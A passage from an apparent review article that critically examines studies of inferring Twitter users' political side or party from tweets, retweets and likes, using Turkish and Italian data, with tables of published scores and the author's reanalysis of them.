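They tested the pipeline on the Trump users and on 5,981 Turkish users whom they had labelled from party names and hashtags in their profiles, checking doubtful cases manually. They did not use label propagation for either set. They named each cluster after its most common label, the most favourable choice. For comparison, they ran the retweet method of Darwish and colleagues and two support vector machines, also based on retweets. They trained one on only the 200 most prolific users and the other on four fifths of the users at a time.

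| Method | Turkey: precision | Turkey: recall | Turkey: F1 | Trump: precision | Trump: recall | Trump: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering by text | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Clustering by retweets | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Classifier, 200 labelled users | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Classifier, four fifths of users | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

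The paper's summary gives precision as 90 per cent and recall as more than 80 per cent. These figures are approximate, since the table lists recall of 0.79 for the Turkish users and precision of 0.89 for the Trump users.

Text and retweets have similar F1 scores, but for different reasons. The published precision, recall and group sizes are enough to estimate how many users each method placed:

| Users | Input | Placed in a cluster | Correct among those placed | Correct among all users |
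|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | Text | 89% | 91% | 81% |
| Turkey | Retweets | 76% | 98% | 75% |
| Trump | Text | 94% | 89% | 83% |
| Trump | Retweets | 79% | 94% | 74% |

The text method classified more users correctly because it left fewer out. But among the users it classified, its error rate was nearly twice that of the retweet method in the American data and about five times as high in the Turkish data. Text is therefore better for classifying as many users as possible, and retweets are better for finding a smaller group that is classified more reliably. However, the text method used HDBSCAN for clustering and the retweet method used Mean Shift, and HDBSCAN may leave out fewer users whatever the input.

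The text method may also have benefited from retweets. The cleaning steps that Rashed and colleagues list include deleting links and the names of mentioned accounts, but not deleting retweets. If retweets stayed in the data, two people who retweeted the same post contributed identical text, which moved their averages closer together. The study would then be comparing two ways of recording retweets as much as it compared retweets with people's own words.

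Rashed and colleagues looked at 30 users in the wrong cluster and found some of the usual difficulties with text, including sarcasm and tweets about other people named Erdoğan. Nine of the 15 misplaced Erdoğan supporters had insulted someone else in tweets that mentioned him, and the encoder may have failed to identify the target. Six of the 15 misplaced opponents had only shared bad news about him without comment.

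### Results by topic

Rashed and colleagues then applied the text method to eight topics, using tweets from the timelines of 168,000 users. This time the labels came from label propagation. Starting with the users labelled from their profiles, they labelled anyone who had retweeted at least ten tweets from one side and none from the other, and repeated this 11 times until nobody new qualified. This produced 652,729 labels. In a check of 200 users, 191 labels were right, one was wrong and eight were impossible to judge.

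The table gives the overlap between clusters and labels. For each side, this is the number of people on that side according to both their cluster and their label, divided by the number on that side according to at least one of the two.

| Topic of the tweets | Users | Overlap, pro-Erdoğan | Overlap, anti-Erdoğan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdoğan | 131,389 | 93% | 92% |
| CHP, the main opposition party | 117,372 | 84% | 86% |
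| Syrians and refugees | 112,459 | 83% | 86% |
| PKK, a Kurdish militant group | 101,845 | 78% | 80% |
| The United States | 75,888 | 84% | 86% |
| Donald Trump | 72,532 | 84% | 83% |
| HDP, a pro-Kurdish party | 67,590 | 82% | 85% |
| Arabs | 39,918 | 79% | 89% |

Overlap is a stricter measure than F1, and these figures correspond to F1 scores of roughly 0.88 to 0.96. Those scores are higher than the 0.84 for users labelled from their profiles, perhaps because label propagation picks committed users or because timelines contain more text. If the timelines included retweets, part of the agreement is also circular, because the labels were based on which users shared the same tweets.

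All the labels refer to Erdoğan, whatever the topic. The figures for Arabs therefore show that his supporters and opponents write differently enough about Arabs to be told apart. They do not measure how well the method detects opinions about Arabs. Separating supporters from opponents is more useful for inferring political leaning, because it means the method can classify users who don't mention the president.

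The two sides often talked about different things. In tweets about Arabs, Erdoğan's supporters wrote about a dispute with the United Arab Emirates, while his opponents wrote about the sale of a telephone company to a Lebanese businessman. Text embeddings tend to group posts by topic, which helps here because the topics happen to divide along political lines.

### Why a contest with two sides suits clustering

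Choosing tweets about a single dispute removes many other potential differences between users. When active users argue about Kavanaugh, their choice of whom to retweet probably depends mostly on whether they support him. People on opposite sides retweet few of the same accounts, so their cosine similarity is close to zero and UMAP is unlikely to place them near each other, which leaves the clustering algorithm only one major division to find.

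Extra clusters are also harmless when there are only two sides. The text method found six clusters among the Turkish users, two of them made up mostly of Erdoğan's supporters. Rashed and colleagues labeled each cluster as one side or the other, so it did not matter if a cluster mixed supporters of two opposition parties.

The election suited this treatment because, although several parties had candidates, Erdoğan had been in power for years and many voters saw the vote as a referendum on him. His supporters used the hashtag #devam ("continue") and his opponents, whatever their party, used #tamam ("enough").

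Rashed and colleagues also scored the text clusters on five groups instead of two:

| Group | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Erdoğan | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Anti-Erdoğan, no stated party | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| IYI, a nationalist opposition party | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| HDP | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| CHP | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Average | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

For the same users and the same clusters, average F1 fell from 0.84 with two sides to 0.74 with five groups. Fewer than half of the CHP's supporters were in the cluster named after their party. Many of the rest were probably in the cluster of opponents with no stated party, which had a fairly low precision. (The paper lists only 29 CHP supporters, but its rows add up to 800 fewer users than its total, so the correct number is probably 829.)

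These results are still impressive for a method that had no information about the parties. The retweet method found only three clusters, one dominated by Erdoğan's supporters, one by opponents with no stated party, and one by IYI supporters. Rashed and colleagues suggest that people retweet anyone they agree with on an issue, including members of allied parties, whereas supporters of the same party use similar language. If so, retweets would be better for identifying a user's side and text for identifying their party. Fagni and Cresci's rerun of the retweet method on Italian users is also relevant to this possibility.

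Sutter, Gourru and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Stance Detection for Social Media Discussions*, tested the method of Darwish and colleagues on several two-sided datasets. They described users by their tweets, retweets, hashtags and the accounts they mentioned, and found that the method does not always work, even when a discussion has two sides.

| Users | Average posts per user | Accuracy |
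|---|---|---|
| US politicians on Twitter | 47 | 98% |
| US politicians and other Twitter users | 94 | 95% |
| Twitter users discussing an Italian referendum | 13 | 95% |
| Twitter users discussing the 2016 Eurovision winner | 6 | 63% |
| Members of a debate forum, all topics | 15 | 57% |
| Members of a debate forum, abortion only | 15 | 54% |

Sutter and colleagues attribute the poor results on the forum to the way people interact there. The method relies on homophily, the tendency of people to connect with others like themselves, but members of a debate forum mostly reply to people they disagree with. The forum's members also used almost no hashtags or mentions, so the method had very little information. A shortage of data is the more likely cause of the poor result on Eurovision, where users had only six tweets each. Those users interacted mostly with people on their own side, so a lack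 of homophily cannot explain the result.

Researchers still use this pipeline, but not always to find which side people are on. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about new data centres, used a language model to label each post as for or against them and explain why. It then converted the explanations into embeddings, reduced these to five dimensions with UMAP and clustered them with HDBSCAN. The clusters represented reasons for supporting or opposing data centres.

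## Eight Italian parties: how the ideology space is built

Separating Erdoğan's supporters from his opponents requires only two groups. Italy in 2019 had more parties to tell apart, several with similar views, so knowing a user's side was not enough to identify their party. Fagni and Cresci started with the parties themselves rather than inferring them from users' behaviour. They compared each user's tweets with posts from eight parties' official accounts, then clustered the users on the results.

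### The parties and the users

In Italy's March 2018 general election, the populist Five Star Movement won 32.7 per cent of the vote, the centre-left Democratic Party 18.7, the far-right League 17.4 and the centre-right Forza Italia 14.0. Fagni and Cresci used these four parties and four smaller ones that together won 8 per cent. Because the Five Star Movement refuses to place itself on the left or the right, they treated it as a pole of its own.

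| Party | Pole | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Communist Refoundation | Left | 1,326 |
| +Europe | Left | 4,335 |
| Democratic Party | Left | 2,377 |
| Five Star Movement | Five Star Movement | 3,206 |
| Forza Italia | Right | 746 |
| League | Right | 2,705 |
| Brothers of Italy | Right | 2,507 |
| CasaPound Italy | Right | 2,997 |

They listed the accounts that had liked a tweet by any of the eight parties and kept those with at least 25 tweets, which left 20,199 people. They downloaded up to 200 recent tweets from each, 3.6 million in all, mostly from August to early October 2019. The table appears to count each user once, under the party their likes indicated. They used these party labels to choose settings and test the method.

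The sample does not represent Italian voters as a whole. The four smaller parties account for 55 per cent of the users, and every user had liked a tweet from at least one party, which makes them more engaged than many people on Twitter.

The government also changed during the collection period. The Five Star Movement governed with the League until their coalition collapsed in August 2019, then formed a new government with the Democratic Party in early September. A tweet supporting the government therefore meant something different at the end of the period than at the start.

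### Learning each party's language from its own account

Fagni and Cresci collected the latest 3,000 tweets from each party's account, including retweets, for a total of 23,791. They then trained a neural network to predict which party posted each tweet from its text alone. The account names served as labels, so nobody had to label the tweets by hand.

This is distant supervision, which Marchetti-Bowick and Chambers describe in *Learning for Microblogs with Distant Supervision* (2012) as training a classifier on noisy signals instead of hand-made labels. To find political tweets, they used tweets containing "Obama" as political examples and random tweets as nonpolitical ones. The classifier learned which other words tend to accompany the name, so it also caught a complaint about "Obummercare" that a search for "Obama" would miss. But the signals can mislead, as when the keyword "liberal"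 brought in a tweet about applying a liberal amount of plaster.

Fagni and Cresci point out that their labels are certain to be correct. This is true of authorship, since the League's account did post the League's tweets. However, accounts also differ in the hashtags they use most, their formatting and the events they advertise. A classifier can use any of these differences to recognise an account, but few of them will help it recognise the account's supporters.

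The network takes a tweet as a string of up to 280 characters and replaces each character with a short list of numbers learned during training. A convolution layer slides a small window along the tweet and detects patterns of neighbouring characters, so it can recognise part of a word or a hashtag wherever it appears. A transformer layer then relates the patterns in different parts of the tweet to one another. The network compresses the result into eight scores between 0 and 1, one for each party.

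The method works from characters, so it needs no Italian dictionary or other language resources. But the network has no prior training in Italian and learns from fewer than 24,000 tweets. Learning that the League's account often names its leader, Matteo Salvini, is probably much easier for it than learning to tell when someone is mocking him. Fagni and Cresci suggest that a language model already trained on large amounts of text would handle such tweets better.

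### Forty numbers for each user

The next step is to run the classifier on all of a user's tweets and keep the five highest scores for each party:

V(U) = [S(U, 1), S(U, 2), …, S(U, 8)]

S(U, i) is the list of the five highest scores that user U's tweets received for party i. Eight parties with five scores each give 40 numbers per user.

A smaller case with three parties, three tweets and the top two scores shows how this works. The numbers are invented.

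| | Party A | Party B | Party C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Tweet 2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Tweet 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Two highest scores | 0.9, 0.6 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.1, 0.1 |

The user's vector is (0.9, 0.6, 0.7, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1). This person looks like a supporter of A who once wrote something typical of B.

Suppose the same person also posts 97 tweets about football, and the classifier gives each of them (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). The average scores for the three parties change from 0.57, 0.37 and 0.07 to about 0.41, 0.30 and 0.29, almost the same as for someone who tweets only about football. The vector of top scores becomes (0.9, 0.6, 0.7, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3), which keeps the evidence for A and B that averaging all the posts dilutes.

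Fagni and Cresci chose five scores per party after early experiments. Keeping more would penalise people who seldom post about politics, while keeping fewer would require a very accurate classifier, because each mistake would have a larger effect.

The method assumes that a tweet with a high score is political, but this can fail because the classifier was trained almost entirely on political tweets and has no "none of these" category. It gave a retweet about the Pope encouraging peace initiatives a score of 0.658 for Communist Refoundation. Because the method keeps a user's five highest scores for each party, an error like this isn't diluted as it would be in an average. Users who post more also create more chances for error. If one non-political tweet in 50 mistakenly got a high score for a given party, 200 such tweets would produce about four false high scores, nearly enough to fill that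 party's five places. Fagni and Cresci propose adding a separate classifier to remove non-political tweets first.

The vectors also reflect whom users retweet, even though they are described as "text-based". Users' timelines include retweets, and a retweet of a party's account repeats text that may have been in the classifier's training data, labelled with that party. Five retweets of the League could be enough to fill all five of the League's places with high scores. To that extent, the method resembles Darwish and colleagues' clustering by retweets, except that it selects the party accounts in advance.

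### Adding informal and hostile tweets

Official accounts write in clean, formal language and mostly promote their own party's work. Ordinary users write in slang and abbreviations, and many spend more effort attacking parties than praising them. A classifier trained only on official tweets is likely to attribute a tweet attacking the Democratic Party to that party, because the party's own account mentions it most.

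An American experiment shows how much difference hostility can make when the training labels come from politicians. In *Party Prediction for Twitter*, Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues (2023) used label propagation to predict the party of Twitter users who had revealed their politics in their profiles. They spread party labels along several kinds of link between accounts, starting from either politicians or other members of the public. The table gives the percentage of public users whose party they predicted correctly.

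| Type of link | Starting from the public | Starting from politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Following an account | 97.5 | 96.5 |
| Retweeting | 97.9 | 95.7 |
| Using the same hashtags | 92.6 | 82.1 |
| Quoting a tweet with a comment | 96.7 | 67.8 |
| Mentioning an account | 92.0 | 58.2 |

Politicians' labels worked almost as well as the public's when the link was a follow or a retweet, but badly when it was a quote or a mention. Pelrine and colleagues suggest that this is because politicians often quote opponents to rebut them. The experiment covered openly partisan users in a two-party country and did not use the text of tweets. But text is ambiguous in the same way as a mention, since people name a party both to support it and to attack it.

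There is also evidence that politicians and their supporters write differently. Baran, Kajstura and colleagues (2022), in *Does Twitter know your political views?*, trained a language model on tweets by ordinary supporters of five Polish parties. When they combined its predictions for 13 tweets per person, it reached an F1 of 0.85 on supporters with clear preferences. It scored only 0.35 on politicians' accounts. Topic may explain part of the drop, because the supporters' tweets all dealt with a few controversial topics and the politicians' tweets may have ranged more widely. Leaving one of those topics out of training lowered the score on single tweets from 0.64 to between 0.40 and 0.48 on that topic.

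Fagni and Cresci tried to close the gap by adding tweets from ordinary users to the training data, a step they call enrichment:

1. They computed the 40-number vector of every party account and every user in the training set, which contained 18,169 of the users.
2. For each party, they selected the 1 per cent of these users whose vectors had the highest cosine similarity to the party's own, and treated them as its supporters. This gave them 1,462 users.
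3. From these users' timelines, they kept the tweets that had scored at least 0.5 for any party, 8,753 in all. They labelled each tweet with its author's assigned party, even if the classifier had attributed the tweet to a different one.
4. They trained a new classifier on the official tweets and the added ones together, and used it to recompute everyone's vector.

The labelling rule in the third step gives the classifier examples of hostility. One user wrote that nothing around was worse than the Democratic Party, and the original classifier attributed the tweet to that party. But its author was among the users closest to Forza Italia, so the tweet became an example of how Forza Italia's supporters write. Similarly, a tweet calling for CasaPound to be punished was relabelled from CasaPound to the Democratic Party. A word-counting method made the same kind of mistake about Jeff Sessions,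 and here the author's other tweets help correct it.

The rule also lets in some irrelevant text. A proverb about chatter making lice and macaroni filling the belly became an example of Forza Italia, and a message wishing students luck in their exams became an example of the Democratic Party.

A more systematic problem is that every party gets about 183 assumed supporters, regardless of how many it really has. Judging by users' likes, that is less than 5 per cent of +Europe's supporters in the training set but more than a quarter of Forza Italia's. The users selected for Forza Italia are therefore more likely to include people who support another party, and the new classifier will be trained on their tweets with the wrong party label.

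The added tweets average only about six per selected user. If these users tweeted as much as the average user, about one in thirty of their tweets scored at least 0.5 for any party. So even for users who closely resembled a party, most of the 40 numbers probably came from tweets the original classifier was unsure about.

Fagni and Cresci credit this step with the whole improvement in party scores from their basic version to their enriched one. But they also changed the clustering algorithm and how they prepared the vectors, so some of the improvement may have come from those changes.

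Schneider and colleagues dealt with formal language in another way, by rewriting official texts in several styles. The new versions keep the party positions attached to the original texts, so there is no need to guess who supports whom. But their content still comes from official politics, so rewriting can add informal wording but not the subjects and insults that supporters come up with themselves.

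### From vectors to named clusters

Fagni and Cresci use UMAP to draw the users on a two-dimensional map, which they call the latent political ideology space. Many supporters of each party gather around the party's account, most clearly for the left-wing parties and the Five Star Movement. Forza Italia's supporters are separate from those of the other three right-wing parties, who partly mix with one another. The middle of the map contains supporters of every party. Fagni and Cresci believe these users are undecided or post very little about politics.

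For comparison, they made a second map with word2vec, an older technique that learns a vector for each word from the words around it. They averaged the word vectors in each tweet, then averaged each user's tweet vectors. On this map the parties' supporters overlapped much more, and several party accounts were in the same area.

The separation of the party accounts on the first map is weak evidence for the method, because the classifier was almost certainly trained on the same tweets that determined those accounts' positions. It should therefore give those accounts very high scores for their own parties. The positions of ordinary supporters are more informative, since the classifier placed most of them using tweets outside its training data.

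It would be natural to assume that the clusters come from this map, and one passage in the paper does describe clustering the two-dimensional positions. The detailed settings indicate otherwise. They refer to a list of four steps, of which only the last is compulsory:

1. Replace each user's vector with a list of their distances to all the other users, as Darwish and colleagues had done.
2. Reduce the number of dimensions with UMAP.
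3. Standardise each number by subtracting its average over all users and dividing by its standard deviation.
4. Cluster the users with k-means, a Gaussian mixture model or Mean Shift.

The best result for parties, an F1 of 0.43, used only the third and fourth steps, with k-means and eight clusters. According to this list, k-means ran on the standardised 40-number vectors, without the extra UMAP reduction. The best result for poles, an F1 of 0.77, used the distances, a UMAP reduction to 64 dimensions, and k-means with three clusters. Neither score therefore shows that the two-dimensional picture is a good basis for clustering. The abstract by Fagni and Cresci describes a "low-dimensional ideology space", but the best result for poles used more dimensions than the 40 in the original vectors.

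Standardising matters because k-means compares users by distance. If the League's scores varied widely between users and +Europe's hardly varied, the League's would dominate the distances. After standardisation, each of the 40 numbers has the same spread across users and so carries similar weight.

Naming clusters by party, with the party accounts as pivots, works cleanly only if the eight accounts fall into eight different clusters, which k-means does not guarantee. If the clusters are named by pole instead, several accounts can share one as long as they belong to the same pole.

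Fagni and Cresci also tested a simpler method, which skips clustering and assigns each user to the nearest party account. But official accounts are atypical of their parties. Their tweets are formal, and their scores are probably inflated because the classifier trained on those tweets. The centre of a k-means cluster can lie among the supporters even if the party's account is at the edge.

### What "unsupervised" means here

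Fagni and Cresci call the method unsupervised because nobody has to label users or tweets by hand. They write that it needs only the party accounts and each party's pole in advance. The method doesn't use any ordinary user's known party to train the classifier or to place the k-means clusters. The classifier itself labels the assumed supporters in the enrichment step.

The party accounts nevertheless supply a great deal of supervision. Fagni and Cresci say that adding more pivots would probably improve the results but make the method closer to semi-supervised, and they stress that they used the minimum of one per party. But those eight accounts also provided 23,791 labelled tweets, so the political input is larger than the number of pivots suggests. The method can fairly be described as using distant supervision to classify tweets and unsupervised clustering to group users.

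The labelled tweets also limit what the space can represent. Its 40 dimensions are scores for eight parties that the researchers chose, and k-means is set to find eight clusters, so a supporter of a ninth party, or of none, still ends up in one of them. The Italian method can detect a political division among users only if they differ in how much they sound like the chosen parties. Clustering by retweets doesn't depend on a list of parties, so it can in principle reveal a group that nobody expected.

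The method uses labels of ordinary users only to choose its settings. Fagni and Cresci made that choice with 604 validation users before testing the method on 1,426 others. The four steps allow at least 36 combinations, counting only the two UMAP output sizes that appear in their settings, 2 and 64 dimensions. The best combination was different for parties and for poles, and different again for the version without enrichment. Keeping the test users separate prevents this search from directly inflating the test scores, but the method was still tuned with labelled users.

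The method still spares researchers the expense of finding and labelling enough supporters of every party. When parties change their policies or allies, as the Five Star Movement did in 2019, a researcher can download the parties' latest tweets and retrain the classifier. But each party needs an official account with enough tweets to learn from, so a new party or a loosely organised movement may be impossible to include.

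## Eight Italian parties: how well the clusters match party labels

Fagni and Cresci tested their clusters on 1,426 users. They inferred each user's party from likes instead of asking, so their scores measure how often a person's tweets and likes indicate the same party. Tweets and likes matched for 42 per cent of users with eight parties, and for 77 per cent with three poles.

### Labels made from likes

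Fagni and Cresci derived the labels from a network of users. They linked two users if both had liked the same party tweet, and weighted the link by the number of party tweets they had both liked. Someone who had liked 30 of the League's tweets would be strongly linked to others who liked the League's tweets, and weakly or not at all to people who liked the Democratic Party's. Fagni and Cresci then divided the network into clusters with the Louvain algorithm and gave everyone in a cluster the same party label.

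Louvain looks for the division with the highest modularity, a measure of how much more weight lies inside the clusters than chance would put there:

M = (1 / 2m) × Σ [A(i, j) − k(i) × k(j) / 2m]

The sum runs over all pairs of users in the same cluster. A(i, j) is the weight of the link between users i and j, k(i) is the total weight of user i's links, and m is the total weight of all links. Suppose 2m is 1,000 and two users have totals of 10 and 20. The expected link weight between them by chance is 0.2. If they liked three of the same tweets, putting them in one cluster adds 2.8 to the bracketed sum. If they have no likes in common, it subtracts 0.2. The algorithm starts with every user alone and moves users to whichever neighbouring cluster raises M most. When no move raises M, it treats each cluster as a single node and starts again.

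The Louvain algorithm determines the number of clusters itself, so it may not produce one per party. *Finding Hidden Swing Voters in the 2022 Italian Elections Twitter Discourse* (Antelmi, La Cava and Pera, 2024) applied it to retweets from before, during and after the campaign. Before the campaign, most clusters that contained politicians matched a single party. During the campaign, politicians from Brothers of Italy, the League, Forza Italia and a small ally were all in one cluster. After the vote, four clusters were linked to Brothers of Italy.

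The network of likes should be cleaner, because it includes only tweets from eight party accounts. Fagni and Cresci report that its clusters had few links between them, and conclude that likes are a very strong signal of political alignment. But the gaps between clusters show only that most people like just one party's tweets, not that they would vote for that party. They do not explain how they matched clusters to parties. If two parties share an audience, as the League and Brothers of Italy may, the line between their supporters could depend partly on the clustering algorithm.

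### Likes as a sign of party support

Fagni and Cresci chose likes over retweets and follows because they considered likes a stronger indicator of political preference. They cite *Your Stance is Exposed!* (Aldayel and Magdy, 2019), but that study does not show that likes are stronger. Aldayel and Magdy trained classifiers to detect stances on five subjects, including abortion and Hillary Clinton. One classifier used the accounts and websites that people interacted with, another used those in the tweets they liked, and a third used the accounts they followed. All three had an F1 of about 71 out of 100, with no statistically significant difference between them.

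People also like tweets for reasons other than agreement. Meier, Elsweiler and Wilson (2014), in *More than Liking and Bookmarking?*, surveyed 290 people who used the feature, then called favouriting, and found their motives "extremely heterogeneous". Some people favourited a tweet so they could find it again.

*Parsimonious data* (Kristensen, Albrechtsen and colleagues, 2017) compared how Danish survey respondents said they would vote with their likes of Facebook posts by parties and politicians. Denmark had nine parties in parliament. For 659 people, a model that used only the latest like predicted the right party 43.9 per cent of the time, and one that used two years of likes did so 60.9 per cent of the time. Among the 468 people with at least seven likes, accuracy was 70.8 per cent.

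The labels in the Italian study are closer to a simpler rule that Kristensen and colleagues also tried, which assigns people to the party they have liked most. This rule was right for 64 per cent of people with at least seven likes. Its accuracy passed 90 per cent only for the 153 people who gave at least 80 per cent of their likes to one party. Telling left from right was much easier, and the models scored between 81 and 96 per cent.

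Baran and colleagues got a better result in Poland, where they labelled users by which politicians' tweets they liked. The labels matched human judgement for 95 per cent of 133 users. They excluded users with fewer than ten likes or with likes tied between parties. Their annotators inferred each user's party from public posts, profiles, photographs and connections, and these judgements may be easier to match than users' own statements of how they would vote.

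Fagni and Cresci mention no minimum number of likes. If the Danish results apply here, a sizeable minority of their party labels may be wrong, though far fewer of the pole labels. Even a method that identified everyone's real party would then score well below 100 per cent against those party labels.

Mistakes in the labels can also favour supervised methods. If Louvain put a certain kind of League supporter in the Brothers of Italy cluster, a classifier trained on those labels could learn to repeat the mistake and be scored as correct. A clustering method doesn't use the labels, so it could repeat the mistake only by chance.

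### Scores for parties and poles

The table shows the main results. "Party scores" are the 40-number vectors that measure how closely a user's tweets resemble each party's, and "enriched" means the tweet classifier was also trained on posts from assumed supporters. The methods in the last two rows were trained on other users' like-based labels.

| Method | Parties: F1 | Parties: accuracy | Poles: F1 | Poles: accuracy |
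|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.131 | 12.6% | 0.339 | 32.4% |
| Always guessing one party or pole | 0.076 | 21.5% | 0.223 | 39.5% |
| Word2vec, clustering | 0.142 | 13.9% | 0.471 | 48.0% |
| Retweets, clustering | 0.354 | 34.6% | 0.710 | 71.9% |
| Party scores, clustering | 0.372 | 35.4% | 0.640 | 63.3% |
| Enriched party scores, nearest party account | 0.330 | 33.9% | 0.659 | 69.8% |
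| Enriched party scores, clustering (the full method) | 0.426 | 42.1% | 0.772 | 77.2% |
| Enriched party scores, supervised classifier | 0.500 | 51.3% | 0.816 | 81.9% |
| Word2vec, supervised classifier | 0.536 | 55.4% | 0.871 | 87.5% |

Fagni and Cresci's "micro" scores are averages weighted by party size, as the row for always guessing one party confirms. That row has a published recall of 0.215 and a precision of 0.046, which is 0.215 squared. A weighted average gives this precision because the guessed party has a precision of 0.215 and makes up 0.215 of the users, while the other parties contribute zero.

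A party's recall multiplied by its share of the users is the share of all users whom the method correctly assigned to that party. Adding these shares across the parties gives accuracy, so the published "micro" recall is the percentage of users the method labeled correctly.

The full method therefore classified 42.1 per cent of users correctly, roughly twice the 21.5 per cent from assigning everyone to +Europe, the largest group. For poles, the published baseline of 39.5 per cent is too low. It seems to come from assigning everyone to the left, which had 39.8 per cent of the 20,199 users, but the right had 8,955, or 44 per cent. Compared with assigning everyone to the right, the method's lead on poles is 33 percentage points instead of 38.

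Enrichment and the clustering changes that went with it raised accuracy by 14 points on poles and 7 on parties. Without them, the party scores predicted a user's pole less accurately than retweets did.

### The same vectors with and without labels

Both word2vec rows represent each user by the average of the word vectors in their tweets. K-means clustering of these averages got 13.9 per cent of users right, barely better than random guessing. A support vector machine trained on the same averages with party labels got 55.4 per cent right, the best result of any method, and was also the best on poles. The averages therefore contained a great deal of political information that k-means did not recover.

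K-means minimises the squared distance between users and the centre of their cluster, so it divides users by whatever varies most. Suppose two numbers describe each user. The first is 10 for people who write about football and −10 for those who write about music, and the second is 1 for the left and −1 for the right. If k-means makes two clusters by subject, every user is at a squared distance of 1 from the centre. If it divides them by politics, the squared distance is 100. It will therefore separate football from music, while a classifier trained on political labels can ignore the first number and classify everyone correctly.

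Real timelines are full of posts about sport, work and leisure, so something like this probably happened to the word2vec clusters, though Fagni and Cresci do not report what the users in each cluster had in common. Part of the failure may also come from how the clusters were named. Several party accounts were close together on the word2vec map. If they also fell into one cluster, the other clusters would have had no suitable party name, and accuracy would have been low even if the users in each one mostly supported the same party. Purity would have distinguished bad clusters from bad names, but Fagni and Cresci give only precision, recall and F1.

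Even on poles, where naming should be less of a problem, clustering the word2vec vectors gave an accuracy of 48.0 per cent, only four points better than assigning everyone to the right-wing pole. Using labels raised the accuracy to 87.5 per cent.

With the enriched party scores, the gap between clustering and the supervised classifier was 9 points for parties and 5 for poles, compared with about 40 on both tasks with word2vec. The supervised results suggest that the party-score vectors contain somewhat less political information than word2vec's. But each of their 40 numbers measures resemblance to a party, so most differences between users' vectors are at least roughly political. The party accounts' tweets therefore partly replaced labelled users.

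Labels helped most in the last step, when the method divided the space among the parties. Fagni and Cresci also tried using users' labels to correct the tweet classifier's confident mistakes, then clustering as before. Party accuracy fell from 42.1 to 38.4 per cent, and pole accuracy rose only from 77.2 to 78.5 per cent. Using a supervised classifier in the last step raised party accuracy, and it raised pole accuracy by more than the corrections did.

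On each task, their method and the best supervised one differ by about 0.1 in F1, which they describe as "non-negligible yet modest". On poles, though, the full method misclassified about 22.8 per cent of users and the supervised classifier about 12.5 per cent, so clustering made nearly twice as many mistakes.

The supervised classifier was trained on up to 18,169 users, and the study does not show how well it would have done with fewer. Darwish and colleagues found that 100 labelled users were enough to train a good classifier for a two-sided dispute. A classifier for eight parties would presumably need more, and anyone deciding whether labelling is worth the effort would need to know how many.

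The word2vec vectors may also have captured the names of accounts that users mentioned or retweeted. Fagni and Cresci describe only two cleaning steps, converting text to lower case and removing very common words such as "the", so these names probably stayed in the text. A supervised classifier could have learned which names go with which party.

### Text compared with retweets

Rashed and colleagues suggested that retweets may be better for identifying a user's side, and text for identifying their party. The Italian results support this only weakly. The full method beat retweet clustering by 7.5 points on parties and 5.3 on poles, so its lead was slightly larger on parties, which fits the suggestion. Retweet clustering had the highest precision on poles when each pole counts equally, at 0.80 compared with 0.75. It did badly at separating allied parties, and almost never assigned anyone to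 the Democratic Party or Forza Italia.

But the retweet method can probably do better than this. According to the published settings, Fagni and Cresci ran Mean Shift on the users' distances from one another without first reducing the dimensions with UMAP, a step that Darwish and colleagues had found essential. Darwish's team had also used retweets about one dispute at a time, whereas the Italian data included retweets on any subject, taken from at most 200 tweets per user.

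Users who seldom retweet are a better test of what text adds. For people with 15 retweets or fewer, the accuracy of retweet clustering collapsed, while the full method's accuracy fell less steeply. This is evidence that the full method uses people's own words, even though the text it reads includes retweets. Its accuracy still fell, so some of its success comes from retweets.

### Members of parliament, quiet users and confident predictions

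Fagni and Cresci tested both methods on the 34 Italian members of the European Parliament with an official Twitter account, whose parties they knew without relying on likes. The full method had a weighted F1 of 0.823 and the retweet method had 0.662, a gap that amounts to only five or six politicians in a group this small. The macro F1 scores were much lower, at 0.651 and 0.377, so both methods probably did worst on parties with few members in the sample.

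The result shows that the method can match text to real party membership, but politicians are easy cases because they write about politics constantly and much of what they post resembles the official tweets in the classifier's training data. Some of their sentences may even have been in that data, if the party accounts retweeted them.

Ordinary users were harder to classify when they had posted less. Accuracy was stable for users with at least 100 tweets, declined below that, and fell sharply below 40, where retweet clustering was slightly better at identifying parties. The average user in the data had 179 tweets, so the main scores come mostly from people with plenty of text. A typical user of a platform may have much less.

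A user's distance from the nearest party account was a good indicator of whether the prediction was right. Fagni and Cresci rescaled the distances so that the closest user was at 0 and the furthest at 1. For users closer than 0.2, F1 was above 0.90 for parties and above 0.98 for poles. They suggest using distance as a confidence score, so that researchers could keep only the predictions most likely to be right.

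How useful that would be depends on how many users are that close, which the method's overall accuracy on parties limits. If it correctly classified 90 per cent of the nearby users, they can make up no more than 47 per cent of the total, even if it was wrong about everyone else. If it correctly classified 30 per cent of the rest, the nearby users would be only a fifth of the total. As with Darwish and colleagues' clusters, very high accuracy is possible for people who closely resemble a party's core supporters, but it is little evidence of accuracy for other users.

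### Neighbouring parties

When the method assigned users to the wrong party, it usually still placed them in the correct political pole. For example, many League supporters lay in the densest part of the Brothers of Italy region, so the method assigned them to that party. Supporters of +Europe were spread over so much of the left-wing area that no single cluster could contain most of them.

Fagni and Cresci write that their predictions for the Democratic Party, the Five Star Movement and Forza Italia were "almost flawless". That is hard to reconcile with the overall average of 42.1. These three parties had 31 per cent of the users, so if the method had correctly identified 90 per cent of their supporters, it would have been right about only 20 per cent of everyone else. Choosing the right pole most of the time and then guessing among its parties would do about as well or better. The results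 for the three parties were probably good but well short of flawless, or else the method was almost useless for the other five.

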